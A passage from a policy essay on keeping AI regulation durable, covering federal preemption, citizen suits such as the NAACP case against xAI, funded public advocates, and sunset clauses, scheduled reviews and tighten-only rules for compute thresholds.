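However, someone has to decide whether the federal or state law is stricter. Suppose a federal law requires developers to report any incident that causes injury within 72 hours, and a state law allows 15 days but also covers a model that escapes its test environment without hurting anyone. A court that compared the laws as a whole might find the state law weaker and strike it down. Congress could avoid this by requiring courts to compare the laws duty by duty and by preempting a state duty only if a company can't obey both laws.

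### Letting citizens sue

The Clean Air Act of 1970 lets ordinary people sue polluters when the government doesn't. Congress added a similar right to the Clean Water Act, and environmental groups used it heavily in the early 1980s, after the Reagan administration cut back enforcement. Factories had to regularly report their discharges, so the groups could often prove a violation from the company's own figures. Published safety frameworks and incident reports could serve the same purpose in AI.

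Companies have tried to block citizen suits by arranging for the state to bring a more lenient case first. In the 1990s, the environmental group Friends of the Earth gave notice that it would sue Laidlaw, which was releasing too much mercury into a South Carolina river. Laidlaw then asked the state to sue. Laidlaw's lawyer drafted the state's complaint, the company paid the filing fee, and the two sides settled for $100,000 on the last day of the notice period. The court let the citizens' case continue because the state had not pursued its own case diligently.

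The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, has brought a citizen suit alleging that xAI ran a gas-fired power plant in Mississippi for its data centre without a permit. In June this year, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case (Moon, 2026, *Justice Department backs xAI in NAACP lawsuit over data center pollution*). On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown ruled that the government could join the case but not end it on its own (The Dispute Index, 2026, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*). She has not decided whether xAI broke the law. The case would not have survived if only the Justice Department could enforce the permit requirement.

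Citizen suits give lawyers and campaign groups a lasting stake in a law, particularly if the losing company pays their fees. These suits would work less well against risks that haven't yet hurt anyone. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 claim damages, because the agency had not sent the others' reports to anyone. State courts can be more permissive about who may sue, but citizens have no right to sue over the main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

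California's Proposition 65 shows the advantages and drawbacks of private enforcement. Anyone may sue a business that fails to warn people about listed chemicals, and private enforcers now send thousands of violation notices a year. The law has survived for 40 years and led some companies to remove chemicals from their products. It has also produced warnings on so many things that people ignore them. In 2018 a judge ruled that coffee needed a warning, and the state exempted coffee the next year.

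### Paying a public advocate to take part

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a different check in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They accepted that regulators get better results by cooperating with companies, but cooperation in private makes capture easy. Their solution, which they called tripartism, was to admit a public interest group as a third party. The group would see everything the regulator sees, sit in on negotiations and have the same power to take the company to court, so it could act if the regulator let a serious violation pass.

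Companies could capture the advocate as well, so Ayres and Braithwaite proposed making groups compete for the role, so that another could replace one that had become too lenient. A zealous group could instead punish companies that cooperate, which would end the cooperation.

The closest thing to a test comes from electricity regulation. Many US states pay a public advocate to argue for consumers when utilities ask to raise prices. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller (2014) found that regulators allowed utilities lower profits in states with an advocate. States that create one may already be tougher on utilities, so the advocate may not explain the whole difference. In workplace safety, David Weil (1991) found that inspections in unionised US workplaces were more frequent and thorough and led to higher fines, which suggests that an informed third party makes officials work harder.

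Public advocates' budgets need as much protection as the regulator's. From 1975 the Federal Trade Commission could pay public groups to take part in its rulemaking. Congress restricted the payments in 1980, during a business campaign against the agency, and later abolished them. California's utility regulator has a more durable arrangement, in which utilities pay the costs of groups that contribute substantially to a decision. An AI law could make AI companies fund such groups through a levy.

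| Defence | Who gains a stake | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Laws in several large states | State officials, companies that have already complied | Makes companies want a national law |
| Federal minimum | State legislators and attorneys general | Disputes over which law is stricter |
| Citizen suits | Campaign groups and lawyers | Plaintiffs usually have to show harm |
| Funded advocate | The advocate's staff and the groups they represent | Legislators can cut the money |

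### Correcting mistakes without giving up the restraint

Anything that makes a restraint last also preserves its mistakes. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals, however small the dose. Laboratories then learned to detect smaller traces, and the ban came to cover pesticide residues with almost no risk. Congress did not fix this until 1996. A law on AI could go out of date much faster. If the price of computation halves every two years, a training run that costs $80 million today will cost $2.5 million in ten years, and a fixed compute threshold would then apply to small companies it was never meant to cover.

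The usual remedy is a sunset clause, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it. The National Taxpayers Union's *Reform Legislation Would Help Sunset Outdated Federal Programs* supports a softer version, in which a commission would review every federal programme and recommend whether to keep it. It is right that many programmes escape regular scrutiny, but an automatic expiry date favours whoever wants the law gone. In 1994, Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. In March 2004, a majority of 52 senators voted to renew the ban as part of another bill, but that bill failed and the ban lapsed in September.

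An expiry date can also help a restraint if it applies to something the industry wants. The preemption in the June 2026 draft would have ended after three years, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. Companies would then have had to persuade Congress to renew it, and if Congress had deadlocked, the states would have regained their powers.

A scheduled review leaves the law in force while officials reconsider it. The Clean Air Act, for example, requires a review of national air quality standards every five years. But officials can ignore the schedule. The standard for lead stayed the same from 1978 until 2008, and officials lowered it by 90% only after a local environmental group sued over the missed reviews and a court set a deadline.

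Some laws let regulators tighten a rule but not loosen it. Since 1987, federal law has forbidden the US Department of Energy to weaken an efficiency standard for household appliances after issuing it. The Bush administration tried to replace a new standard for air conditioners with a looser one in 2002, and a federal appeals court stopped it in 2004. Such a law is strong protection against a regulator that changes its mind under pressure, although Congress can still amend it.

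| | If nobody acts | Can it fix a rule that is too strict? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The restraint ends | Yes, by ending it |
| Scheduled review | The restraint stays as it is | Yes |
| Tightening only | The restraint stays as it is | Only if the legislature acts |

A rule that can be tightened but not loosened works well for duties such as testing and incident reporting, which are unlikely to become harmful with time. It works poorly for compute thresholds, because a regulator may need to raise them as hardware gets cheaper. To guard against lobbying for a higher threshold, the law could require the regulator to first publish its evidence and get the agreement of a scientific panel with no financial ties to developers, and could allow lawsuits if the regulator skips either step.
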